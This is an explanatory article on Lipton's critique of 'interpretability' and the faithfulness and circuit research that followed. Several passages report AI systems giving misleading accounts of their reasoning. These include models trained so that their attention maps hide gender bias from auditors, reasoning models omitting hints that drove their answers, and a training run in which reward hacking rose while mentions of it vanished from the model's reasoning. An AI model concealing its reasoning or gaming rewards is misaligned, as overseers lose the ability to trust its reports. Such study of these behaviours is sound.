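# How Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" shaped faithfulness research and mechanistic interpretability

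## Lipton's argument that interpretability has no single meaning

In machine learning, interpretability is a broad term for people's understanding of a trained model. In supervised learning, a model begins as a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm takes a large set of inputs paired with the right outputs and adjusts the parameters until the formula predicts the outputs well. A model trained on CT scans and their diagnoses can then assign a probability of cancer to a new scan, but the training procedure doesn't provide a reason for the model's answer. If the only orange objects in the training images are basketballs, an image classifier may label every orange object a basketball and still score well on test images where only basketballs are orange.

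People want reasons for a model's decisions. Someone denied a bank loan may want to contest a false premise behind the decision, or to apply again with better chances. A doctor may hesitate to treat a patient based on the output of a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, usually with far more parameters than anyone could read. By the mid-2010s, researchers were responding to this demand with many methods that they described as interpretable.

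Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, questioned the description in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an April 2015 blog post on KDnuggets. A workshop paper with a slightly different title followed in June 2016, and Lipton revised it in March 2017. The magazine *ACM Queue* published a fuller version, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in its May–June 2018 issue, and *Communications of the ACM* published nearly the same article that October.

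*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that papers often presented algorithms as interpretable, but few defined the term. Either researchers shared an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". To decide, Lipton examined why researchers wanted interpretability and what they described as interpretable. Both varied widely, and Lipton concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. The survey is selective, with no count of papers and no rule for choosing them, so it cannot show how widespread the confusion was. A few clear disagreements are still enough to show that the literature had no common definition, which is all the argument requires.

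### Five aims behind one demand

The usual measures of a model's quality only compare its predictions with the correct answers. Lipton reasons that if people also ask for an interpretation, they must care about something those measures miss. For example, an employer may want hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write a mathematical function that measures ethics. Lipton finds five such aims in the literature.

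Trust is the most common reason given for wanting interpretability, and the hardest to define. If it means confidence that the model will predict accurately, then testing accuracy should be enough and interpretability is unnecessary. It may instead mean a subjective feeling of ease, or a willingness to hand over control. For handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Nothing is lost by relying on a model that errs only where people also err, but one that fails on cases people find easy still needs a supervisor.

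Researchers who pursue causality hope that the patterns a model finds will reveal causes in the world, although supervised learning finds only associations. Transferability concerns how a model behaves when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model from Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital then used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics might lose the treatment that had kept their risk low. Informativeness means giving a human decision-maker something useful beyond the prediction, such as a set of similar past cases. The remaining aim is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts already used predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and high accuracy gives little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate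 by race.

An explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the others. A list of similar tumours may help a radiologist without revealing anything about how the model works, and a list of similar cases would be of little use to a defendant who suspects that race affected a risk score.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton divides interpretability methods into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works. A post-hoc explanation is information drawn from a trained model, and it need not show how the model works.

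Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to the training algorithm. Lipton calls transparency of the whole model simulatability, which means that a person could use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton expects disagreement over it to span only a few orders of magnitude because human cognition is limited. A large model may also need few steps to make a single prediction. For example, a decision tree, which sorts cases through a chain of yes-or-no questions, can have a vast number of branches but ask only a few questions about any one case.

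Decomposability, or transparency of a model's parts, means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Later researchers who break networks into circuits pursue something close to this. Because the inputs must also make sense, a model that runs on anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic. Algorithmic transparency is an understanding of the training procedure, such as a proof that it will converge to a unique solution. Such proofs exist for linear models but not for deep networks (those with many layers). Lipton observes that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

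A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Lipton warns that these weights are fragile, even though linear models seem clearly decomposable because each weight looks like the strength of one association. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

The paper gives no figures for this, but a small invented population shows how it happens. Suppose older people are more likely both to catch flu and to have had the vaccine.

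| Group (invented numbers) | People | Flu cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, unvaccinated | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| Younger, vaccinated | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Older, unvaccinated | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Older, vaccinated | 800 | 80 | 10% |

With vaccination as the only input, the model compares 84 cases among 1,000 vaccinated people with 56 among 1,000 unvaccinated people. Least squares, the standard fitting method, gives

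risk = 0.056 + 0.028 × vaccinated

and the vaccine appears to raise the risk by 2.8 percentage points. With age as a second input, the same method gives

risk = 0.04 − 0.02 × vaccinated + 0.08 × older

and the vaccine appears to lower the risk by 2 points. The sign changes because 80% of the vaccinated are older, against 20% of the unvaccinated. When the model has no input for age, the extra risk of the older group, 0.08 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.048, ends up in the weight on vaccination and turns −0.02 into +0.028.

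Both models are simulatable, because anyone could work through them by hand, and each weight correctly describes an association given the other inputs. A reader can go wrong by drawing a conclusion about vaccines from the weight, which is what someone with a causal aim wants to do.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Lipton describes four kinds of post-hoc explanation: text explanations, visualisations, local explanations and explanations by example. A visualisation might plot a network's internal representations in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, or alter an image to activate chosen units and show what they respond to. An explanation by example reports the cases that the network represents most similarly to the one being explained, much as a doctor cites case studies to support a treatment.

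Lipton describes a system in which one model learns by trial and reward which actions to take, and another turns the first model's internal state into text explanations. The second model learns to reproduce what human players said about their own play. Nothing in that process checks the explanations against the first model's computation, so they "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear". This problem later became a research field, and researchers defined faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning and plausibility to people as separate properties.

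The sentence is safely dated to the March 2017 revision, not the June 2016 workshop paper. For the system, Lipton cites *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), which its journal accepted only in October 2016. Lipton had already raised the underlying worry in a 2015 KDnuggets post, where he imagined a model with a million inputs and asked whether a summary of the few most prominent ones would "faithfully describe the model's behavior".

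The citation also looks misplaced. Krening and colleagues built an agent that learned to play Mario Bros. from human advice, so the explanations in their study go from person to machine. The system in *Rationalization* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, February 2017) is a much closer match. Harrison and colleagues recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, collected 225 pairs of actions and remarks, and used these to write a grammar of typical explanations. A translation network then learned to turn game states and actions into sentences from that grammar. Harrison and colleagues openly relax the requirement that an explanation be faithful to the algorithm's decision process, so the gap that concerned Lipton is a deliberate design choice here. They want quick accounts that an operator without technical training can follow, but they concede that such accounts could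 harm someone who needs to know why the algorithm really acted as it did.

Local explanations deal with one input at a time, and the best known is the saliency map, a picture of which parts of an input most affect a model's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the linear case. If the score for a class *c* were a weighted sum of the pixels in an image *I*,

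S_c(I) = w·I + b

then the size of each weight in *w* would give the importance of the matching pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it, with the gradient as its weights:

w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀

A single backward pass through the network computes this gradient. The map then shows the largest gradient magnitude across the colour channels for each pixel. Bright regions are where a small change would move the score most.

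Lipton is cautious about saliency maps because the approximation holds only near I₀. A linear model has one set of weights for every input, but a saliency map may look very different after a single pixel is moved. A map that seems to show what a network "is focusing on" may therefore mislead.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, provided experimental support. They took 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and searched for changes too slight for a person to notice that would alter the saliency map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label. They found such changes for plain gradients and for two more elaborate methods. In their examples, the highlighted area moves from the object to parts of the picture that no person would think relevant. This is a harsher test than the single-pixel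 change Lipton mentioned, because they deliberately chose changes that would disturb the map and spread them over many pixels. Still, two images that look the same and receive the same label should have similar explanations, and often these did not.

In the 2018 text, Lipton added the more general complaint that work on text explanations had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred. He also said that work on visualisation still lacked a rigorous standard of correctness.

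### Why linear models are not always more interpretable

Lipton argues that whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, as is popularly believed, depends on the definition. Linear models do have the advantage in algorithmic transparency. Simulatability depends on size, because a person could step through a compact network more easily than a linear model with a vast number of inputs. Decomposability depends on the inputs. Linear models often rival deep networks only after experts have reworked the raw data into elaborate inputs whose meaning is hard to state, while networks can use data in nearly its original form. In Lipton's earlier work on clinical records with David Kale and Randall Wetzel, linear models approached the accuracy of recurrent networks only by losing decomposability. Deep networks also have an advantage in post-hoc interpretation, because they learn rich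 internal representations that post-hoc methods can draw on.

This leaves much of the usual preference for linear models intact. In the KDnuggets post, Lipton grants that neural networks may be harder to understand when there are few inputs. He also accepts that linear models have the better record in the study of the natural world, though he sees no theoretical reason why that must continue.

### Three demands on any claim

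Near the end of the paper, Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, end up with "misleading but plausible explanations". He cites a human precedent in which journalists and social scientists found that universities and employers attributed decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, often disguising racial or gender discrimination. This warning goes further than his remark about game-playing agents, whose training did not check explanations against decisions, because tuning explanations to please an audience favours those that hide the real grounds.

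Lipton's advice can be read as three demands, although the paper does not list them this way. Anyone who calls a model or method interpretable should define the term, give evidence that the model or method meets the definition, and say what purpose it serves. The first two demands come from the paper's closing discussion, where Lipton asks for both with every claim of interpretability. Researchers can show a form of transparency directly, but for a post-hoc method they need to state a clear objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. The third demand comes from the discussion of the five aims. A claim can meet some of these demands and fail others. Anyone can verify that the one-input flu model is simulatable, yet it would be a poor guide to whether to vaccinate. A saliency map has an exact mathematical definition, but that definition does not show whether the map helps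 a radiologist.

Lipton's short follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), is mainly about the purpose of interpretability. Lipton complains that researchers cite doctors who refuse to trust a neural network but seldom ask those doctors what they want. Some demands may be impossible to meet. For example, if borrowers insist that whoever decides on their loan must understand what a loan is, no interpretation method can make a supervised model acceptable to them.

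Lipton still sees value in interpretability. The KDnuggets post calls the desire for it "often sincere and often justified", and the magazine text allows that post-hoc explanations can be useful even when they leave the mechanism obscure. The follow-up also criticises people who dismiss interpretability because human decisions are opaque too. Lipton replies that people can explain their actions by drawing on a broad knowledge of the world, and that hardly anyone who denies this stops asking others for their reasons. In Lipton's view, the dismissers make the same mistake as the enthusiasts, since neither side settles on a definition. A linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but not in the sense of explaining which forces in the world its predictions depend on. Human decision-makers are nearly the reverse, since they are not simple but can offer explanations of that kind.

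Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt returned to the point in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which lists interpretability among the "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for terms that combine several meanings. They accept that such a word can name an aspiration, but in a technical argument it causes confusion because two papers that seem to address the same question may be about different things.

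## The faithfulness response: define one property and test for it

One way to meet Lipton's demand for a definition and evidence is to pick one property that a good explanation must have and look for explanations that lack it, rather than defend interpretability as a whole. Researchers who do this keep opaque models and post-hoc explanations, because people already rely on such models and want explanations of their outputs. They can test for the property without knowing a network's true reasoning. For example, if a saliency map stays the same after researchers scramble the network's weights, the map cannot be describing what the network learned.

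### Scrambling the network behind a saliency map

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this reasoning into two tests. The weight-randomization test replaces a network's learned parameters with random numbers. The main version works back from the output layer towards the input, and the researchers compute a new map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The label-randomization test trains a second network on data with shuffled labels. That network can memorise the shuffled labels, but it does no better than chance on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, they reveal nothing about how images relate to labels.

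Plain gradients, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, passed both tests because its maps changed substantially. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of the image. Guided Backprop failed. It also computes a gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps did not change, no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. With shuffled labels, the maps changed a little but still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps, also failed.

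Some other methods gave a mixed result. They roughly multiply each pixel by its gradient, so for a linear model with weights *w* the map is

E(x) = x ⊙ w

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A black pixel has the value zero and stays zero whatever the weights, so the outline of a digit survives even when *w* is random. In the experiments, the signs of these maps became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, yet a bird in a photograph remained visible. Anyone checking by eye would have seen the bird and felt reassured.

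The failed maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a one-layer network that slides a 3×3 filter *w* over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+m) · w_km, for k and m from −1 to 1

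where *a* is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch, neighbouring values of *a* are all the same and the map is flat. At an edge they differ, so the edge shows up even if the filter is random.

Adebayo and colleagues share Lipton's distrust of explanations that merely look right, but none of their 43 references is to Lipton, so the list gives no sign of influence. They also make only modest claims for methods that pass their tests. Plain gradients passed, although Ghorbani and colleagues had already shown that an imperceptible change to a photograph can greatly alter its gradient map.

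The failures are open to dispute as well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task may have produced them. In a standard image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A random network's map may highlight it for want of anything else, and a trained network's map should highlight it too, so the two can match even if the method works. In causal terms, the task affects both the trained model and the test images, and so confounds the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks:

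Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the map for image *x* and model *M*, M_t is a model trained on task *t*, M′ is a random model, and the last term is the probability that an image like *x* comes from task *t*. The original test covers only ordinary tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks where a correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, it was given two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop now passed, and its maps highlighted only the espresso. They show only example maps for two methods, without scores, but one such task is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop's maps don't depend on the model at all. They don't recommend Guided Backprop over plain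 gradients. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, so their result doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a Guided Backprop map of an ordinary photograph.

### The dispute over attention

A parallel argument concerned networks that classify text. These networks compute an internal state for each word, and an attention layer gives each state a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The prediction depends on the weighted sum of the states, so the weights seem to show which words mattered.

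Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace rejected that reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. They also replaced the weights in trained models with very different ones and often got almost the same prediction. They argued that if many sets of weights fit the same prediction, no single set can be its faithful explanation.

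Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their replacement attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review has 179 tokens (roughly, words), so many different sets of weights can produce the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original predictions while moving their attention as far from the original as possible. They succeeded, but for a given loss of accuracy in matching the predictions, the attention moved less than Jain and Wallace's results had suggested.

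The substitute weights were usually less informative too. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.700 with the substitute weights, 0.863 with equal weights for every word, and 0.905 with the original weights. But on hospital records of anaemia, the substitutes did as well as the originals.

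Wiegreffe and Pinter trace much of the disagreement to definitions, citing Lipton. Attention offers partial transparency of the kind Lipton calls decomposability, because people can understand what one part of the model means. Jain and Wallace wanted to know how the input words drive the output, which Wiegreffe and Pinter match to Lipton's transparency of the whole model. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that rival sets of weights count against attention by that standard, but not if an explanation only has to be plausible. They borrow Lipton's contrast between whole and part but not his full test of simulatability, since nobody in the dispute asks whether a person could work through the network's arithmetic.

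Lipton joined the dispute on the sceptical side. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Danish Pruthi, Lipton and colleagues trained models with a penalty for attending to words they should not use, such as gendered pronouns when predicting someone's occupation. The models lost little accuracy and still relied on the forbidden words, but their attention maps no longer showed it. In a human study, the maps led participants to think that a gender-biased model ignored gender. Jain and Wallace had shown that alternative attention weights exist, and this experiment showed that a developer could train a model to display them and mislead an auditor, much as Lipton had warned.

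### Separating faithfulness from plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers in natural language processing test explanations without agreeing on what they are testing for. They distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. As Lipton did with his example of a game-playing agent, they note that a component trained on human explanations can be plausible without being faithful.

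Jacovi and Goldberg credit the distinction between faithful and plausible interpretations to Bernease Herman (2017), who wrote of "persuasiveness" instead of plausibility, and to Wiegreffe and Pinter. They cite Lipton's 2018 article only for cataloguing what people want from interpretations, and they trace the term "faithful interpretability" to 1985. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the idea of a plausible but possibly unfaithful account from Cynthia Rudin and from Mark Riedl, a co-author of the Frogger study.

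To show why the difference matters, they imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge then bases a legal decision on reasons the model never used.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with the reasons people consider correct is no better, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should expose bad reasoning. Their argument is convincing for models in ordinary use, but less so for models like Yona and Greenfeld's espresso detector, where the researchers designed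 the task and knew which object should matter.

Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the predictions with highlighted words, distrust those with highlighted punctuation, and make better decisions as a result. The highlights are useful even though the highlighted text did not affect any prediction.

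Rudin proposes building interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that someone still has to verify that a model is "inherently interpretable", and point out that attention was once considered so. This is perhaps the best argument for defining faithfulness and testing for it, because switching to another kind of model does not remove the need for a test. The argument is weaker for very small models, whose arithmetic anyone can check.

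Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests of faithfulness.

| Assumption | What it asserts | When an explanation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | It differs between models that make the same decisions, or it leads to different decisions from the model's own |
| Prediction | A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | It differs between similar inputs with similar outputs |
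| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Erasing the parts it ranks highest leaves the decision unchanged |

Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitation models rely on the model assumption, and Ghorbani and colleagues' altered photographs rely on the prediction assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg report the three assumptions without defending them, and all three are doubtful. Two programs can produce the same sorted list by different procedures, so matching outputs do not prove matching reasoning. In the phrase "not good", each word's contribution depends on the other word.

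Researchers mostly used the assumptions to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this to continue indefinitely if faithfulness is all or nothing, because an explanation loses information by simplifying and so will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to judge faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful enough only for a certain group of similar inputs. They offer no formula for the degree and leave finding one as a challenge to the field.

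Pruthi, Lipton and colleagues proposed a different kind of graded score in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020). A student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions and sees the teacher's explanations during training, but not in the final test. The explanations score well if they improve the student's imitation. Because they are absent from the test, they cannot help simply by giving away the answer. The differences between explanation methods were fairly consistent across several kinds of student. The score has a clear purpose and does not depend on what people find convincing. But it measures how much explanations help the student imitate the teacher, and a student could learn to match the teacher's answers by reasoning differently.

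### Testing what language models write about their reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, so its faithfulness matters in practice. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to the prompt. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Leaving out such a hint is good evidence of unfaithfulness, but reasoning that mentions it may still leave out something else.

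Different tests can give very different results for the same model. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) applied three tests to explanations that Google's Gemma 2 models wrote after answering common-sense questions. The counterfactual test adds a word to the question and marks an explanation as unfaithful if the word changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it. CC-SHAP estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two. Their own test, Causal Faithfulness, makes a similar comparison after altering the model's internal states. Higher scores mean more faithful explanations.

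| Gemma 2 model | Counterfactual test | CC-SHAP | Causal Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| 2B-chat | 57 | 74 | 25 |
| 9B | 20 | 35 | 18 |
| 9B-chat | 57 | 89 | 39 |
| 27B | 20 | 40 | 34 |
| 27B-chat | 59 | 15 | 37 |

The three scales are not comparable, but tests of one property should rank the models similarly. The largest chat model comes first on the counterfactual test, last on CC-SHAP and second on Causal Faithfulness. With only 100 questions per task, small gaps mean little, but a drop from 89 to 15 between two chat models is unlikely to be due to chance. Yeo and colleagues blame CC-SHAP's attribution method, which feeds the model unnatural combinations of words. They also cite Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who argued in 2023 that most such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of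 training language models for self-consistency, likewise treats several chain-of-thought tests as forms of it.

Measures of faithfulness still disagree in newer work. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares several measures on two models whose expected order was known from what their reasoning disclosed. Every measure distinguished the models, but one of the measures meant to test whether the answer needs the reasoning ranked them in the wrong order. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), examines tests that alter the written reasoning, the model's parameters or its internal mechanisms. Training that improves a model's result on one kind of test may not improve its result on another.

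Researchers at the leading companies also differ in how much they emphasize unfaithfulness. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) believe their team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the view that chain of thought is often unfaithful. In a 2026 study of models that covertly sabotage research, Anthropic still treats reasoning transcripts with caution because they may be unfaithful.

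Training can make a model's reasoning less open, even if it was fairly open before. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalized the model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, where a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

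If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. On this rough estimate, the model left far more shortcuts out of its reasoning but gave up few of them. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

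Lipton warned about developers who tune explanations to satisfy users. The mechanism in Google's run was much the same, though nobody was trying to please an audience, because training rewarded a cleaner explanation without ensuring cleaner behaviour. The proposal in *Position* to train models on faithfulness measures therefore also needs care, since a model could learn to score well on one measure while its reasoning remained misleading in ways the measure doesn't detect.

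### How far the tests meet Lipton's demands

Jacovi and Goldberg provide the definition that Lipton asked for, but it depends on the model's "true reasoning process", and they raise the question of what that is without settling it. Each test therefore measures a substitute, such as whether an explanation changes when the model's weights do, or whether it mentions a hint the model was given. As a result, two papers can both report faithfulness but measure different things, which is the same problem Lipton described for the broader term "interpretability".

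These tests provide much stronger evidence for rejecting an explanation than for accepting one. If a saliency map stays the same after the network's weights are randomized, it does not explain what the network learned, at least on the task tested. But a map that changes may still be wrong, and a chain of thought that mentions one planted hint may leave out other influences.

Lipton's demand for a purpose needs a separate answer, because faithfulness matters more for some uses than for others. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues start with the purpose of detecting misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. They call the property this requires monitorability and built a set of tests for it. A chain of thought could be good enough to catch misbehaviour but still be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. To check that account directly, researchers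 would have to find out what the network computes.

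## The mechanistic response: explain a network by its parts

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers divide a network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description by changing parts and observing how the output changes. This is the most direct attempt to supply the definition and evidence Lipton asked for, because a claim about one small part can be precise enough for an experiment to disprove.

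### A term coined against saliency maps

Chris Olah, who started OpenAI's interpretability team, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, quote two social-media posts in which he explains why. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted saliency maps, and a senior one told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would distinguish work on circuits, so that such sceptics would reconsider it. Lipton had also been wary of saliency maps, but in these posts Olah attributes his choice of name to his colleagues' distrust.

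*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the OpenAI team's series on circuits, gives a diagnosis similar to Lipton's. It compares interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers don't agree on what to study or how to judge results. It also quotes Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the sanity checks for saliency maps: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." The essay's 44 references don't include Lipton, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

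Later papers cite Lipton, mostly in passing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites the article for the variety of motives and methods in interpretability before narrowing its own subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it once for the field's long struggle with unclear terms, and once for the point that models built to be interpretable do not always give people the understanding they wanted. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists it in a footnote among overviews of pre-mechanistic interpretability. None of these papers credits Lipton with the idea of studying circuits, so the case that studying circuits addresses Lipton's concerns has to rest on the circuits research itself.

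### Reading a curve detector from its weights

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They argue that its basic units are features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, but is often just one neuron. Weights connect features into circuits, and the researchers claim that people can read algorithms from those weights.

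Their main example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons show curves, as do the ImageNet photographs that excite it most. The neuron also responds to artificial curves close to its orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotate a photograph, the neuron's response fades and the next neuron in the family responds more strongly.

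The weights show how the neuron detects curves. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an earlier, cruder curve detector to the full detector of the same orientation, and the large positive weights in the grid form a curve. At each point along that curve, a small piece of curve at the matching angle excites the full detector, while a piece at the opposing angle inhibits it. Olah and colleagues then used their account of the algorithm to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and they report that this detector behaves much like the original neurons.

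The hand-built detector is the most persuasive evidence, since a badly mistaken account would probably have produced a bad detector. Still, the essay gives no score for the match. It also says that the role of many smaller weights is unknown and that something other than curves may occasionally excite the neurons.

Olah and colleagues say that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They offer this as an alternative to judging interpretability by benchmarks or user studies. A claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole model, but they hope that researchers can eventually break the larger claims down into smaller ones.

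In Lipton's terms, Olah and colleagues were looking for decomposability in the kind of model where it seemed least likely. Lipton's warning that the weights of linear models can be fragile matters less here, because the claim about curve detectors concerns only what this network computes, not causes in the world. Lipton also complained that visualisation lacked a standard of correctness. Olah and colleagues used visualisations only to suggest what a neuron detects, and their other tests could contradict those suggestions. But Lipton's definition of decomposability requires an explanation of every input, parameter and calculation, and they had explained only small parts of one network.

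### Neurons with several meanings

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings, so no single intuitive explanation fits it.

They also found a likely cause. One layer of the network contains a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition, and believe it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. A small invented example shows how two neurons can store three features, as directions 120° apart:

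cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), dog = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three features now affect the first neuron. To recover a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. If only a car is present, the sum is about 1 for car and −0.5 for each of the other two features, so discarding negative values leaves just the car. If all three are present at full strength, the activations cancel to zero and the information is lost. The method works as long as few features occur together.

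Sparse autoencoders try to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations *h* as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *f* is that feature's strength on the current input, and *m* is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Researchers train for an accurate sum with few active features, hoping that each direction will have one meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a flurry of such work after promising results from Anthropic in 2023, but note that the resulting features still need resource-intensive causal tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the method presupposes the theory that features are linear directions and that few are active at once.

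Researchers disagree about how well single neurons serve as the parts to explain. After thousands of hours studying them, Olah and colleagues believe that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable. Sharkey and colleagues are less hopeful because single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of feature. They conclude that networks do not divide naturally into neurons or layers.

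Both views could be partly right. The cat-and-car neuron has several meanings across all images, but perhaps only one in any given photograph. If most neurons behaved like this, researchers could often explain a particular output using the network's own parts, without a learned dictionary that varies with its training. But Olah and colleagues take their examples from InceptionV1, so they do not show whether this holds for language models.

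### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) extended circuit analysis to a language model and used numerical tests to evaluate the circuit they found. Co-author Jacob Steinhardt and Lipton had together criticised the word "interpretability" four years earlier, although the paper does not cite Lipton. The team studied how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

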